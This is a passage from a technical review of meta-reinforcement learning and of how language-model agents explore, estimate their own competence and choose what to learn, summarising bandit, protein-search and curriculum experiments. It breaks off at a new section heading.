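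The prediction objective did not improve every measure. On the Tiger tasks, exact beliefs were slightly easier to recover from the bottleneck of the agent trained only on reward. On the slot machines with fixed payouts, the recurrent layer was further from the exact belief in the agent with the prediction objective than in the reward-only agent (21.37 against 11.43). The compact summary in the agent with the prediction objective was in the bottleneck, which feeds the policy.

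Kuo and colleagues also report better generalisation with the prediction objective. They trained both agents on dynamic Tiger with 70% accuracy and tested them at 80% without further training. The agent with the prediction objective scored −15.94, close to the optimum, while the agent without it scored −25.56. However, the agent without it had also fallen short at 70%, so part of the gap may come from a worse policy in the original task. In another test, the agents first learned the oracle task with winners only among machines 1 to 5, then continued training with winners among 6 to 10. The agent with the prediction objective learned the new version faster, but again it had an advantage on the original task.

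### DeepMind's Adaptive Agent

The same training scheme can run on far richer tasks, although nobody can then compute the exact solution for comparison. The best-known attempt is DeepMind's Adaptive Agent (AdA), which Bauer, Baumli and colleagues describe in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023). They trained it in XLand 2.0, which generates simulated 3D worlds and games, some with other players. "Production rules" in these worlds turn objects into other objects when some condition holds, so an agent may have to experiment to find out how to make the object it needs. It receives reward only while it satisfies the goal.

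Each task can last several trials. The world resets between trials but the agent's memory does not, so the agent can use one trial to prepare for the next. Genewein and colleagues say that the training set has 25 billion distinct tasks and that AdA adapts to new ones within tens or a few hundred seconds of interaction, without changing its weights. That is about as fast as people adapt. On new tasks, AdA typically experimented first, then refined its solution in later trials.

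Bauer and colleagues attribute the result to a vast and varied set of tasks, a large memory based on the transformer (the type of network behind language models), and an automatic curriculum. Adaptation improved in regular ways with larger networks, longer memory and richer tasks. The curriculum samples and tests candidate tasks, then adds the suitable ones to the training set, giving priority to those at the edge of the agent's ability. If the prior is the frequency of tasks in training, as Ortega and colleagues argue, the curriculum also changes the prior. An agent that mostly practises on tasks it can barely do should come to expect such tasks.

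A Bayesian predictor loses little by starting with a wide prior. Ortega and colleagues bound its total extra loss, compared with a predictor that knew the true task, at $\log_2 (1/P(\theta))$ bits, where $P(\theta)$ is the prior probability of that task. If 25 billion tasks were equally likely, the bound would be about 35 bits over the whole sequence, however long it is. The bound does not carry over to agents that act, which may need a million tries to find a 20-bit password. It also does not limit the loss on a task that had zero probability in training.

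Few projects have matched AdA's scale. In *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) call it a rare exception in a field that mostly studies toy problems, because adapting its commercial game engine took a team of developers. Other projects train on recorded behaviour instead. *Vintix II* (2026) uses over 700 million recorded steps from 209 tasks in ten domains, with 46 more tasks for testing. It reports a substantial improvement on new tasks over its predecessor, which adapted well on its training tasks but had only limited success on new ones.

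### When the training tasks are the wrong ones

Suppose every slot machine in training pays out either 20% or 80% of the time, with the two kinds equally common, and the agent then meets one that pays out half the time. It wins 55 of its first 100 pulls, an ordinary result for such a machine. Each win favours 80% by 4 to 1, and each loss favours 20% by 4 to 1, so the odds in favour of 80% are $4^{10}$, or about a million to one. An exact Bayesian whose prior matched the training machines would be almost certain that the payout rate was 80%, while one with a uniform prior would estimate it at about 55%.

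A trained network might do something else. Only about one in 200 million training episodes of 100 pulls would contain exactly 55 wins, so the network has had almost no feedback on how to respond to such a history. Its behaviour can go wrong because the prior is wrong, or because the network no longer approximates Bayes' rule.

Genewein and colleagues designed an experiment that helps separate these causes. They trained networks to predict coin flips in sequences where a new coin replaced the old one at unannounced moments, and compared them with two exact algorithms, PTW and LIN. PTW assumes that a sequence has a change at its midpoint with probability 1/2, that each half has one at its own midpoint with probability 1/2, and so on. LIN considers every possible set of change points. Networks trained on sequences that fitted either algorithm's assumptions predicted about as well as that algorithm,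 although some training runs fell short on the PTW sequences.

The researchers also tested the same networks on sequences with randomly spaced changes, which fitted neither assumption. Networks trained on LIN's sequences did about as well as the LIN algorithm, so they still behaved like Bayesian predictors with that prior. Networks trained on PTW's sequences were slightly more robust than PTW.

When the coin changed at regular intervals in training, the networks learned the schedule and performed as well as an algorithm that is given the times of the changes. With a coin that never changes, they would wrongly reset their forecast to 50% after each scheduled interval, even if every toss had landed heads.

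All the networks in this test had trained on sequences of 256 steps, and their losses relative to PTW grew as the test sequences lengthened towards 4,096 steps. This is partly because the networks had only learned to imitate the results of PTW's rule, which PTW can apply to a sequence of any length. Part of the gap also comes from PTW's prior, under which the likely change points depend on the sequence's length.

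Theoretical work supports the distinction. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) studies a simplified transformer and divides its error into a part due to uncertainty about the task, which even the Bayes-optimal predictor has, and a part due to the network's distance from that predictor. When inputs differ from those in training, only the second part incurs a penalty, in proportion to how far the input distribution has shifted. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of OOD Generalization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives error bounds for agents whose actions help determine what data they see.

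New tasks can also differ in kind from the training tasks. A robot that has pushed blocks of many weights has a good basis for handling another weight, but perhaps none for opening a drawer. *Context Representation via Action-Free Transformer Encoder-Decoder for Meta Reinforcement Learning* (Soufi Enavati, Honari and Najjaran, 2025) cites earlier tests in which leading methods usually struggled to adapt to a new manipulation task after training on ten or even 45 others. Forty-five tasks are a small sample of what a robot arm can do, and a network can learn to recognise each of them without learning what they have in common.

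Grigsby and colleagues varied the number of environments and the number of goals separately. Their agents moved around a 9 by 9 grid in which each cell had its own reward, and the cells could be arranged in more than $10^{120}$ ways. After training, each agent had six episodes to adapt to a new combination of layout and rewards. Agents did better on these if they had trained on more layouts or more sets of rewards, but only a varied mixture of both closed the gap between familiar and new tasks. The agents learned from recordings of random behaviour, which Grigsby and colleagues concede is slightly unfair to this kind of training.

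In another experiment, a simulated humanoid robot had to copy human movements under different winds and strengths of gravity. The robot used another kind of agent, which learns many behaviours without rewards and later works out which one suits a given goal. The numbers are errors in the positions of the robot's joints, so lower is better.

| Training | Familiar conditions | New conditions |
|---|---|---|
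| Normal conditions only | 117.2 | 194.7 |
| Varied conditions | 132.7 | 151.6 |
| Varied conditions, with a module that infers them | 121.5 | 145.9 |

Varied training made the robot better in new conditions but worse in familiar ones, because without the module that infers the conditions, it had to use movements that were acceptable on average. Adding the module recovered most of that loss and brought a modest improvement in new conditions.

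Grigsby and colleagues combine the two approaches in an agent called MetaBFM, which trains on rewards where designers can supply them and learns other behaviours without rewards. They report that it can match ordinary meta-training on familiar goals and pursue goals outside the training set. It still depends on varied environments, which they expect to become easier to generate than good reward functions.

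A designer can also put several slot machines from one casino in each episode and change the casino between episodes. The agent then has a reason to learn from the first machines how quickly to trust the next one. Meta-training can thus produce an agent that revises its view of how machines vary, but its assumptions about how casinos vary stay fixed in its weights as it plays.

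## How language-model agents explore

Like a meta-trained agent, a language model playing a slot machine learns without changing its weights, using its context, the text it receives before each choice. But nobody chose its training text to reward good exploration, so the argument that meta-training leads towards Bayes-optimal behaviour does not guarantee that the model will explore well.

*Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known early test, which used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. These are 2023 models, so the results are now mainly of historical interest, but later researchers have reused the design and measurements.

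### Five buttons

In the main test, the model chose among five buttons 100 times. The best button gave a reward 60% of the time and the others 40%. Before each choice, the model read a description of the problem and the results so far. The researchers varied whether the options were buttons or advertisements, whether the prompt included a hint about the need to explore, and whether the history was a raw list or a summary with each button's count and average. They also varied whether the model reasoned in writing first, and whether it named one button or gave a probability for each.

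With the plainest prompt, GPT-4 stopped pressing the best button early and never returned to it in more than 60% of the 500-round runs. Krishnamurthy and colleagues call this a suffix failure. More rounds would not help, because the model gets no new evidence about a button it no longer presses.

This can happen to a greedy agent that presses each button once, then always presses the one with the highest average. The best button has a 40% chance of losing on its first press, and there is an 87% chance that at least one of the others wins. If both happen, the best button's average stays at 0 while the average of any button that has won stays above 0, so the agent never presses the best button again. This sequence alone occurs in 35% of runs. In 48% of simulated 100-round runs, the greedy agent never pressed the best button in the second half, compared with 2% for an upper-confidence rule and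 1% for Thompson sampling.

When GPT-4 had to give probabilities, it made the opposite mistake and kept pressing all the buttons about equally often. The only configuration that avoided both problems combined GPT-4 with a hint to explore, a summarised history and a repeated reminder to reason in writing. In 40 runs of 200 rounds, its suffix failure rate was 3%, compared with 12% (about four more runs) when the same prompt had a raw history. The median reward was higher with the raw history, because rewards over 200 rounds are too noisy to reveal a failure that affects a minority of runs.

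### Three explanations

An agent may stop exploring because it has no usable estimate of its uncertainty. For example, if it can't tally a long list of results, it won't notice that it has tried some button only once. It may also have an estimate but not act on it. Or it may start with a strong prior from pretraining, in which case exploring little could be the right choice given that prior.

Different changes to the task should help in each case. A ready-made summary of past results should help an agent that can't keep track of them, but not one that ignores what it knows. Renaming the options without changing the payouts should affect an agent only if its prior depends on the names.

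By this test, GPT-4's problem was more than difficulty keeping track of past results. When Krishnamurthy and colleagues replaced the raw history in the plainest prompt with a summary, suffix failures occurred in six of ten runs, compared with five of ten before. GPT-4 now chose the button with the highest average 99% of the time. The summary included the number of presses behind each average, but GPT-4 did not act on how low some of those numbers were.

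### Telling a model to explore

If a model can explore but doesn't do so unprompted, a small change in the prompt's wording might be enough to make it explore. In *Exploration with Foundation Models*, Sasso, Conserva and colleagues (2025) compared two instructions for maximising reward in a bandit (slot-machine) problem. One told the model to do so by "pulling the arm with the highest probability of success", and the other by "finding out which arm has the highest probability of success".

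The tests covered GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 and Gemini 1.5, all now old models. The explicit wording reduced regret considerably, while models given the implicit wording often committed early to a poor option. The explicit wording contains no information about the payouts, so it cannot have supplied a missing estimate. At least part of the problem was therefore in how the models used the information they already had.

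With the better prompt and two options, GPT-4 did about as well as the standard algorithms when the payout probabilities differed by at least 0.4, but struggled when they differed by 0.2. Smaller differences require more precise estimates, so poor estimates may also have contributed to its difficulty. When the models searched a grid of 25 cells for a hidden reward, they often revisited cells, even when the prompt told them to use their record of visited locations to plan the next move.

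### Training a model to explore

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Greedy Wins*, trained small Qwen 2.5 models on bandit problems with five machines. In supervised training, the models learned to imitate worked calculations of upper confidence bounds. In reinforcement learning, they received reward for the payouts, for low regret, or for choosing the same machine as the upper-confidence rule. The prompt always included each machine's play count and average payout, so the models never had to tally results.

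The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter model on machines with noisy payouts. The last column gives the share of runs in which the agent never chose the best machine in the last 150 of 300 pulls.

| Agent | Average reward | Best machine chosen | Suffix failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen before training | 0.79 | 63.1% | 0% |
| Supervised training | 1.05 | 81.3% | 6.2% |
| Rewarded for payouts | 1.01 | 79.8% | 4.7% |
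| Rewarded for low regret | 1.01 | 81.1% | 6.2% |
| Rewarded for matching the rule | 1.05 | 85.7% | 9.4% |
| Upper-confidence rule | 1.04 | 80.6% | 4.7% |
| Thompson sampling | 1.00 | 78.5% | 0% |
| Greedy | 1.01 | 71.7% | 25.0% |

Training greatly improved the average reward but introduced suffix failures that the original model did not have. Each agent had 64 runs, so the difference between 9.4% and 4.7% is only three runs.

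The written reasoning of the model trained to match the rule suggests why it gave up on machines too soon. In 98% of cases it mentioned the score

$$\bar r_a + C\sqrt{\frac{\ln(n_a+1)}{n_a}},$$

where $\bar r_a$ and $n_a$ are again the machine's average reward and number of pulls. The correct rule has $\ln t$ in the numerator, where $t$ is the total number of pulls, so the bonus for a neglected machine keeps growing. With $C=0.5$, the correct bonus for a machine pulled twice is 0.70 after 50 pulls and 0.84 after 300. In the model's version it stays at 0.37, so the model may never retry a machine that disappointed it early.

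Chen and colleagues trace this to the training signal. Late in a run, the upper-confidence rule nearly always picks the machine with the highest average, so a model can earn most of the reward for imitation by doing the same. The original Qwen model had the same summaries but chose the machine with the highest average only 65% of the time. Training therefore changed how the model used the estimates, giving the averages more influence than the uncertainty about them.

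Greedy behaviour can be reasonable. A Bayes-optimal player sometimes abandons the best machine too, and the model with the most suffix failures earned slightly more than the rule it imitated. Its habits become harmful if it has to play for much longer, or if avoiding a disastrous run matters more than a good average. The training runs lasted only 50 pulls, and the example prompt does not state the number remaining, which determines how much exploration is worthwhile.

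### Gathering evidence and drawing conclusions

In a bandit, each choice both earns reward and provides information, so a bad choice does not show whether the agent had a bad estimate or failed to use a good one. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) separates the two possibilities. In its task, one of four buttons shows red 90% of the time, while the others show red or green with equal probability. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, then says which one favours red. Only this final answer counts. In each round, up to three buttons are unavailable.

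Each button starts with a 25% chance of being the right one. If the player presses a button and sees red, its chance rises to 37.5%, and if the player sees green, it falls to about 6%. The best strategy is to always press the available button most likely to be right, then name the most likely one at the end, which succeeds 67.8% of the time. A player can therefore gather information poorly by spreading presses too widely rather than by being greedy.

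The researchers measured the player's losses from drawing conclusions and from gathering evidence. They found the first by comparing the player's answers with those Bayes' rule would give from the same evidence. The second is the rest of the gap between the player and the best strategy.

People succeeded about 61% of the time, as did the best model, GPT-5 mini. But people lost 1.5 percentage points because of the evidence they gathered and 5.8 because of the conclusions they drew. Models that reasoned at length before each response lost an average of 5.1 points because of the evidence they gathered and 2.9 because of their conclusions. In eight models tested with both short and long reasoning, long reasoning reduced the loss from conclusions by 10.9 points and the loss from gathering evidence by 3.0.

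The clearest evidence that a model's estimate may not guide its actions is that the models could usually work out which button their evidence favoured at the end of a game, but pressed that button less often than people did during the game. Too little reasoning does not seem to explain the difference, since one open model, gpt-oss-20b, wrote more when choosing what to press than when giving its final answer. Models may instead work out the probabilities properly only when asked for the answer, in which case they would not have the estimate when choosing a button.

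Guiomar and colleagues looked for the estimate inside gpt-oss-20b by recording the network's activity as it played. In one example game, the evidence first favoured button C and then button A. With long reasoning, the activity shifted from a pattern associated with choosing C to one associated with choosing A. With short reasoning, it stayed near the pattern for C. This is only one game. The researchers also did not alter the activity to see whether the choices changed, so the pattern may reflect the decision without causing it.

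### When the names suggest an answer

*Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) tested the influence of pretraining by changing only the names of the options. Three options paid 75, 50 and 25. Payouts in the main comparison were fixed, so trying each option once was enough to find the best. The names were meaningless strings, ranks such as "Highest" and "Lowest", words with good or bad associations, or descriptions the model could judge from general knowledge. A misleading version swapped the names of the best and worst options.

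The table shows regret when the model recommended clothes to a user, on a scale where 0 means always choosing the best option and 1 means always choosing the worst. The standard upper-confidence rule, which ignores names, scores 0.15.

| Model | Meaningless names | Ranks: helpful / misleading | Descriptions: helpful / misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.16 | 0.01 / 0.90 | 0.04 / 0.86 |
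| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.47 | 0.00 / 1.00 | 0.07 / 0.91 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.15 / 0.22 | 0.07 / 0.56 |

Qwen explored about as well as the standard rule when the names were meaningless. It had the same payouts and the same summary of past rewards in every condition, so its prior probably explains the collapse with misleading names. OLMo's regret was already high with meaningless names, so a prior based on names cannot be its only problem. The names had little effect on Gemini, except when it had to judge descriptions of clothes against the user's preferences and the climate.

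The misleading names work much like the dogmatic prior that can keep AIXI at a bad machine, because an agent that keeps choosing "Highest" never sees a result that contradicts the name. Still, relying on names is often sensible. When the names were helpful, Qwen and OLMo had far lower regret than a rule that has to try everything. Whether their prior is too strong depends on how often names mislead in the environments where people use these models.

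When Austin and colleagues changed the payouts to −25, −50 and −75, the models explored much more, although the differences between options stayed the same. A model may expect a good option to pay a positive amount, so a negative result would count as evidence against the name. Adding the same amount to every payout does not change the upper-confidence rule's choices.

Agents explored slightly more when warned that names might be misleading, and considerably more when also instructed to explore. The warning, with or without the instruction, usually reduced regret when names were misleading and increased it when they were helpful. These effects varied widely in size, and each condition had only ten runs.

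### Recent models in a simulated laboratory

The models in these experiments are either old or relatively small. *Explore or Confirm?* (Karim and Keon, 2026) tested three models from 2026 that are more capable (GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro), along with two from 2025. It did not test GPT-6 Astra, whose results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that it can explore some unfamiliar environments efficiently.

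In the Wellocate benchmark, the model searches for a good protein variant among 160,000 candidates, each a string of four letters. It has 60 measurements, in 15 rounds of four. It can use each one to measure a new candidate or re-measure an old one, since readings vary by about 7% around the true value. Only 7% of candidates are viable, and the simulator rejects requests to measure the others, normally without using up a measurement. At the end, the model nominates one candidate and receives that candidate's true value as its score, which can be at most 8.76.

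The "guessing rule" in the table is a simple program that re-tests its best candidate a fixed number of times per round and otherwise tries candidates that differ from it by one letter. The artificial data come from a formula. GB1 is a real protein whose letters the researchers scrambled so that models couldn't answer from memory.

| Agent | Re-tests, artificial data | Score | Re-tests, GB1 | Score |
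|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 74.9% | 7.62 | 63.3% | 4.78 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.0% | 7.70 | 91.9% | 1.12 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 91.0% | 7.76 | 96.0% | 0.84 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44.1% | 7.67 | 19.4% | 6.36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14.0% | 7.69 | 11.1% | 4.90 |
| Guessing rule | 23.8% | 7.87 | 0.9% | 6.09 |

Opus 4.7, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 used most of their measurements to re-test candidates. On GB1, DeepSeek tried an average of only 2.4 different candidates per campaign. Karim and Keon gave the models different kinds of help on the artificial data. Neither a summary with each candidate's average and standard error nor a description of how the data worked changed the share of re-tests by more than five percentage points. A list of untried candidates reduced re-testing in all three models. On GB1, the list also brought the final scores of Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek much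 closer to the guessing rule's.

The three models used between half and nearly all of their measurements on re-tests, even when readings were exact and a second measurement could reveal nothing new. Poor estimates of uncertainty cannot explain these re-tests. Karim and Keon conclude that the models ran out of new candidates worth trying. A bandit experiment could not have revealed this problem, because a bandit prompt lists every option.

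Gemini 3.1 Pro had the opposite problem. It explored about as well as the guessing rule but often nominated a candidate it had measured only once. If two candidates have true values of 7.5 and 7.9, the worse one looks better about 31% of the time with one reading of each, and about 16% of the time with four. Replacing the model's last round of orders with re-tests of its leading candidates recovered only about a quarter of what the model lost by nominating the wrong candidate, so it would have needed to re-test throughout the campaign.

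GPT-6.1 Sol came closest to a sensible balance. On GB1 it scored slightly higher than the guessing rule, though that lead is uncertain. On the artificial data, every model scored lower than the rule, by at most 0.25. The comparison favours the rule somewhat, because Karim and Keon waited until after the runs to choose the number of re-tests that gave it the best average score. The models also had no tools and no memory beyond the record in the prompt. A model that could write a program to generate candidates might do much better.

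### Keeping beliefs outside the model

Language models often work as parts of larger systems, in which an orchestrator decides which model or tool to use next. *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions Between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (Chen, Lv and Xie, 2026) describes how such systems already use bandit algorithms to choose models and tools. *Position* (Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the orchestrator should also keep explicit Bayesian beliefs about the task and choose actions by expected benefit and cost. The language models would supply evidence but not need to be Bayesian themselves.

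If $r_t(y)$ is the probability of outcome $y$ after message $t$, and source $i$ sends message $z_t$, the update is

$$r_t(y) \propto r_{t-1}(y)\,p_i(z_t\mid y)^{\alpha_i}.$$

The term $p_i(z_t\mid y)$ is the probability that this source would send that message if $y$ were true, estimated from past tasks. The exponent $\alpha_i$ reduces the influence of unreliable sources.

Suppose the orchestrator assigns a program a 70% chance of working. Delivering a working program is worth 1, delivering a broken one is worth −3, and handing the job to a person is worth 0. Delivering the program now is worth −0.2 on average, so without a check the orchestrator should hand the job over. But it could first consult a checker that approves 90% of working programs and 30% of broken ones. With $\alpha_i=1$, approval raises the chance that the program works to 87.5%, and delivery is then worth 0.5 on average.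 The checker has a 72% chance of approving, so the check is worth 0.36, and the orchestrator should run it if the resources it uses are worth less than that.

The main argument for this arrangement is that a model's next-word probabilities don't measure how likely its work is to be correct. A model can divide probability among several phrasings of the same answer, or produce a wrong answer fluently. Papamarkou and colleagues also cite evidence that models' predictions often violate conditions that Bayesian updating should satisfy. A separate belief state can be short, and people can inspect it and correct it against results. Models' own estimates of success also need to be checked against results, because they are often too high.

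The accuracy of this calculation depends on assumptions about how much the sources overlap. If a second checker always repeats the first one's verdict, its approval adds no information, but an orchestrator that treats the two as independent raises the probability to 95%. Setting $\alpha_i$ to 0.5 for both would correct this exactly, because the two approvals would then count as one. In practice, somebody has to estimate this overlap. Papamarkou and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest updating cautiously and handing doubtful cases to a person.

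Papamarkou and colleagues also concede that prompting alone works well for many short, low-stakes tasks, and that there is little evidence that systems perform worse without an explicit Bayesian layer. They support their proposal with worked examples, but not with an experiment that compares it with simpler orchestration. Upper-confidence rules and reinforcement learning are alternatives that need no explicit posterior.

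In the experiments with summaries, models often failed to act on the counts and averages in their prompt. An orchestrator could help because it would use these figures to choose the action itself. But it can only weigh the hypotheses and actions it has been given. In one of Papamarkou and colleagues' examples, the orchestrator investigates whether a memory leak, a timing fault or a change in an outside service caused a system failure. If the cause is something else, the orchestrator still divides all of its probability among these three. An orchestrator would also need a source of new candidates to help the models that kept re-testing the same few proteins.

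## Predicting one's own success and learning

An orchestrator that offers a job to an agent needs an estimate of how likely the agent is to succeed. If the job will come up many times, it also needs an estimate of whether the agent would improve with practice. A competence estimate is an agent's prediction of whether it will succeed at a task with its current abilities, and an estimate of learning capacity is a prediction of how much it could improve.

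Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025), in *MAGELLAN*, measure competence as the probability $P_t(g)$ that an agent achieves goal $g$ after $t$ episodes of training. The gain from $k$ more episodes of practice on that goal is then

$$P_{t+k}(g) - P_t(g).$$

An agent can be right about its present competence and wrong about how much it will improve with practice, or the reverse. Suppose a robot earns 1 for each drawer opened and currently succeeds 20% of the time, but can pay a person 0.5 per drawer to open them instead. With 100 drawers, paying for help would leave it with 50. If the robot needs only ten attempts to reach 90%, it should do the work itself, because it would earn about 2 from the first ten drawers and 81 from the rest. If its gripper is too weak for it ever to improve, it would earn only 20 and should pay. Its present competence is 20% in both cases, so knowing that figure exactly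 isn't enough to make the choice.

With fewer than 18 drawers, paying for help is better even for the robot that can learn. Suppose this robot correctly expects to reach 90% after ten attempts, but wrongly believes it already succeeds 60% of the time. It would still make the right choice with 100 drawers, but with ten it would turn down help worth 5 and earn only 2.

An agent that learns by adjusting a neural network usually has to estimate both its competence and this gain from its own record.

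### Seeking progress instead of error

Suppose an agent has three prediction tasks to practise and records its error on each over two periods.

| Task | Error in the earlier period | Error in the later period |
|---|---|---|
| Already mastered | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Pure noise | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Learnable | 0.40 | 0.30 |

An agent that always practises the task with the highest error gets stuck on tasks whose outcomes are random, because practice doesn't reduce that error. It can avoid this by choosing tasks according to learning progress, which is the measured fall in error over a recent period. The agent then practises a learnable task until it has mastered it, and moves on when the error stops falling.

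Schmidhuber proposed in 1991 that a curious agent should earn reward for improving its predictions. In 2007, Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, Frédéric Kaplan and Verena Hafner built a robot on this principle. It divided its experience into regions, tracked its prediction error in each and favoured the regions where error was falling fastest. Gaven, Oudeyer and colleagues cite several later experiments in which people free to choose among activities also used their own progress to decide what to do.

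An agent can also avoid pure noise by seeking out situations where an ensemble of networks disagrees. But disagreement estimates how much the agent could learn from more data, while learning progress measures whether it is learning. If a task is too hard for the networks, they may keep disagreeing without improving, and an agent that seeks progress would give up on the task.

Measuring progress takes a lot of data. If the agent makes 100 right-or-wrong predictions per period, its error rate on coin flips will differ between two periods by about 0.06 on average, just by chance. That is more than half the real improvement on the learnable task. With 1,000 predictions per period, the average difference falls to about 0.02.

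### Plateaus

Past progress predicts future progress poorly when learning starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off. For example, an agent's success rate on a task over seven periods might be 0%, 0%, 5%, 45%, 85%, 90% and 90%.

| Success rate now | Gain over the last period | Gain over the next period |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 points | 5 points |
| 5% | 5 points | 40 points |
| 45% | 40 points | 40 points |
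| 85% | 40 points | 5 points |
| 90% | 5 points | 0 points |

An agent that relies on the middle column neglects the task just before practice would help most, and overrates it once there is little left to learn. At the start, its record on the task looks the same as its record on an impossible one, so it cannot tell the two apart from its past results on that task alone. It needs other information, such as which skills the task depends on.

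Gaven and colleagues see progress-seeking agents' ability to avoid getting stuck on plateaus as a strength. It is one when the plateau is permanent, but when the plateau is temporary, the agent gives up too early. Gaven and colleagues define learning progress as future improvement, but note that nearly all methods use past improvement instead. The exception they name is a 2024 Bayesian model by Kumar and colleagues, which predicts progress.

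### Estimating competence at untried goals

An agent with thousands of goals cannot keep testing itself on each. It could update the estimate of its competence at a goal only when it practises that goal, but it would then miss transfer, the effect of practising one goal on competence at another. Experts can group similar goals to account for transfer, but the groups may be wrong.

MAGELLAN, the method Gaven and colleagues introduce, uses a language model's sense of which goals are alike:

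1. The agent, a small language model, attempts a goal and records whether it succeeded.
2. A separately trained copy of the model, with a small added network, learns from recent attempts to predict the probability of success for any goal described in words.
3. The method compares this estimator's prediction for each goal with the prediction of an older saved version. The size of the difference is the estimated progress, and a fall in competence counts as much as a rise.
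4. The agent usually picks its next goal with a probability proportional to this estimate, and otherwise picks at random.

The method can therefore generalise from some goals to estimate progress on others that the agent has never tried. The estimate still compares the present with the past, so it doesn't predict the future.

The researchers tested MAGELLAN in Little-Zoo, a text world they designed, with 25,000 goals. Of these, 80% were impossible, 16% involved picking things up, 3.2% growing plants, 0.7% growing herbivores and 0.1% growing carnivores. The harder goals depend on the easier ones. For example, growing a lion requires plants, which need water. After 500,000 episodes, MAGELLAN was the only method without expert-defined groups of goals to reach 90% success in every category. A method that used such groups learned faster.

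MAGELLAN's estimates of success on goals outside the training set differed from the agent's actual success rate by 0.11 on average. The error was 0.53 for a method that tracked each goal separately and assumed zero competence at anything untried. On the carnivore goals, however, the separate-tracking method had an error of 0.00 and MAGELLAN had an error of 0.30. The agent trained with separate tracking never learned to grow carnivores, so its estimate of zero was correct. But MAGELLAN's agent did learn to grow them, which the other agent's estimate gave no reason to expect.

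The plateau problem appeared when Gaven and colleagues replaced all the goals after the agent had mastered grasping and growing plants and had stopped making progress. MAGELLAN then had no basis for choosing one goal over another, and the method with expert groups found new learnable goals faster. A random choice among the five expert groups, one of which holds all the impossible goals, lands on an animal group 40% of the time, while a goal drawn at random has a 0.8% chance of involving animals.

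### Choosing plans by predicted success

In *Metacognition for Unknown Situations and Environments (MUSE)*, Valiente and Pilly (2024) use competence estimates to choose actions. One version of their system extends the world-model agent DreamerV3 with a network that predicts, from the world model's internal state, whether the agent will succeed and how soon. Before each action, the agent runs the world model ten steps ahead and repeatedly adjusts the internal state in the direction that raises predicted success. The policy then acts on the adjusted state, which represents a more promising situation than the real one. The method doesn't guarantee that the agent can reach that situation.

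MUSE trained on ten robot-arm tasks and then had 20 attempts at each of ten new ones. It solved seven of the new tasks, while DreamerV3 solved none. MUSE also predicted success or failure correctly 92% of the time, compared with 39% for DreamerV3, but this comparison is unfair because DreamerV3 doesn't predict success. Valiente and Pilly counted each of its reward estimates above the median as a prediction of success, so half of its predictions would be of success even if it always failed.

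The other version uses a language model to do household tasks in a text game. At each step the model writes five possible continuations, a separate network estimates the chance that each leads to success, and the agent takes the first action of the one with the highest estimate. The table compares it with ReAct, which alternates written reasoning with actions, and Reflexion, which adds written lessons from earlier attempts.

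| Agent | New tasks solved without practice | After five practice episodes |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 35% | 35% |
| Reflexion | 45% | 51% |
| MUSE | 84% | 90% |

It is unclear how much of this lead comes from the competence estimates. Without practice on the new tasks, MUSE's estimates were right only 60% of the time, but it already led Reflexion by 39 points. Practice raised the estimates' accuracy to 85%, but MUSE's success rate rose by only six points, the same as Reflexion's. Valiente and Pilly had also trained MUSE's language model on successful episodes, which they say helps it outperform the other two.

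MUSE predicts whether a plan will succeed, but not what the agent would learn from trying it. If the drawer-opening robot always chose the plan most likely to succeed, it would pay for help even with 100 drawers to open.

### Who should control the learning

People designed the rules by which MAGELLAN chooses goals and MUSE chooses plans. Liu and van der Schaar (2025) argue in *Truly Self-Improving Agents Require Intrinsic Metacognitive Learning* that an agent needs to take over such decisions to keep improving across many kinds of task. They divide this control over learning into metacognitive knowledge (what the agent can do, what tasks demand and which ways of learning work), planning (what to learn and how) and evaluation (whether the learning worked). Their example is an athlete who takes up a new sport. She knows she has stamina but little agility, plans her drills accordingly, and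 hires a coach when practising alone stops helping. They call the control intrinsic if the agent makes the decisions as it learns, and extrinsic if a fixed mechanism designed by people makes them.

One premise is that fixed mechanisms fail when the tasks change. The example of STaR, which trains a language model on its own reasoning whenever that reasoning led to the right answer, shows only that some fixed mechanisms are narrow. STaR needs problems with known answers, so it can't be applied directly to learning fine motor skills. MAGELLAN's rule for choosing goals is also fixed, but its choices change as the agent improves. In Little-Zoo, an agent with more help from experts learned even faster. Whatever an agent uses to revise its own way of learning is itself a mechanism that somebody designed or that the agent learned earlier.

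The other premise is that a fixed mechanism becomes less suitable as the agent's abilities grow. Liu and van der Schaar cite work by Song and colleagues in which self-improvement stalled as a model's ability to produce solutions outgrew its ability to check them. This is a problem for a fixed loop, but an agent in charge of its own learning would have it too, because it would use the same weak judgement to decide what to practise and whether the practice had worked. External tests can avoid this problem, because a program that runs the agent's code doesn't depend on the agent's judgement of that code.

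Liu and van der Schaar support their view with three systems. STaR leaves nearly all decisions about learning to its designers. Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, chooses its own tasks and did better than a version that followed a curriculum written by experts. Generative Agents are simulated characters who reflect on their experiences and revise their plans. The more decisions about learning an agent made, the more varied and lasting its development seemed to be. But the systems do entirely different things, and the simulated characters weren't trying to acquire skills. The Voyager comparison is the most relevant, but it tests only the choice of tasks, because the agent's way of learning each skill is fixed.

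The paper acknowledges that its hypothesis needs systematic study. It also predicts that the best arrangement will divide control between people and agents, because an agent left entirely to itself could get stuck in unproductive loops or develop unsafe behaviour. How much control people should hand over depends partly on how well agents can assess themselves.

### Language models' estimates before they start

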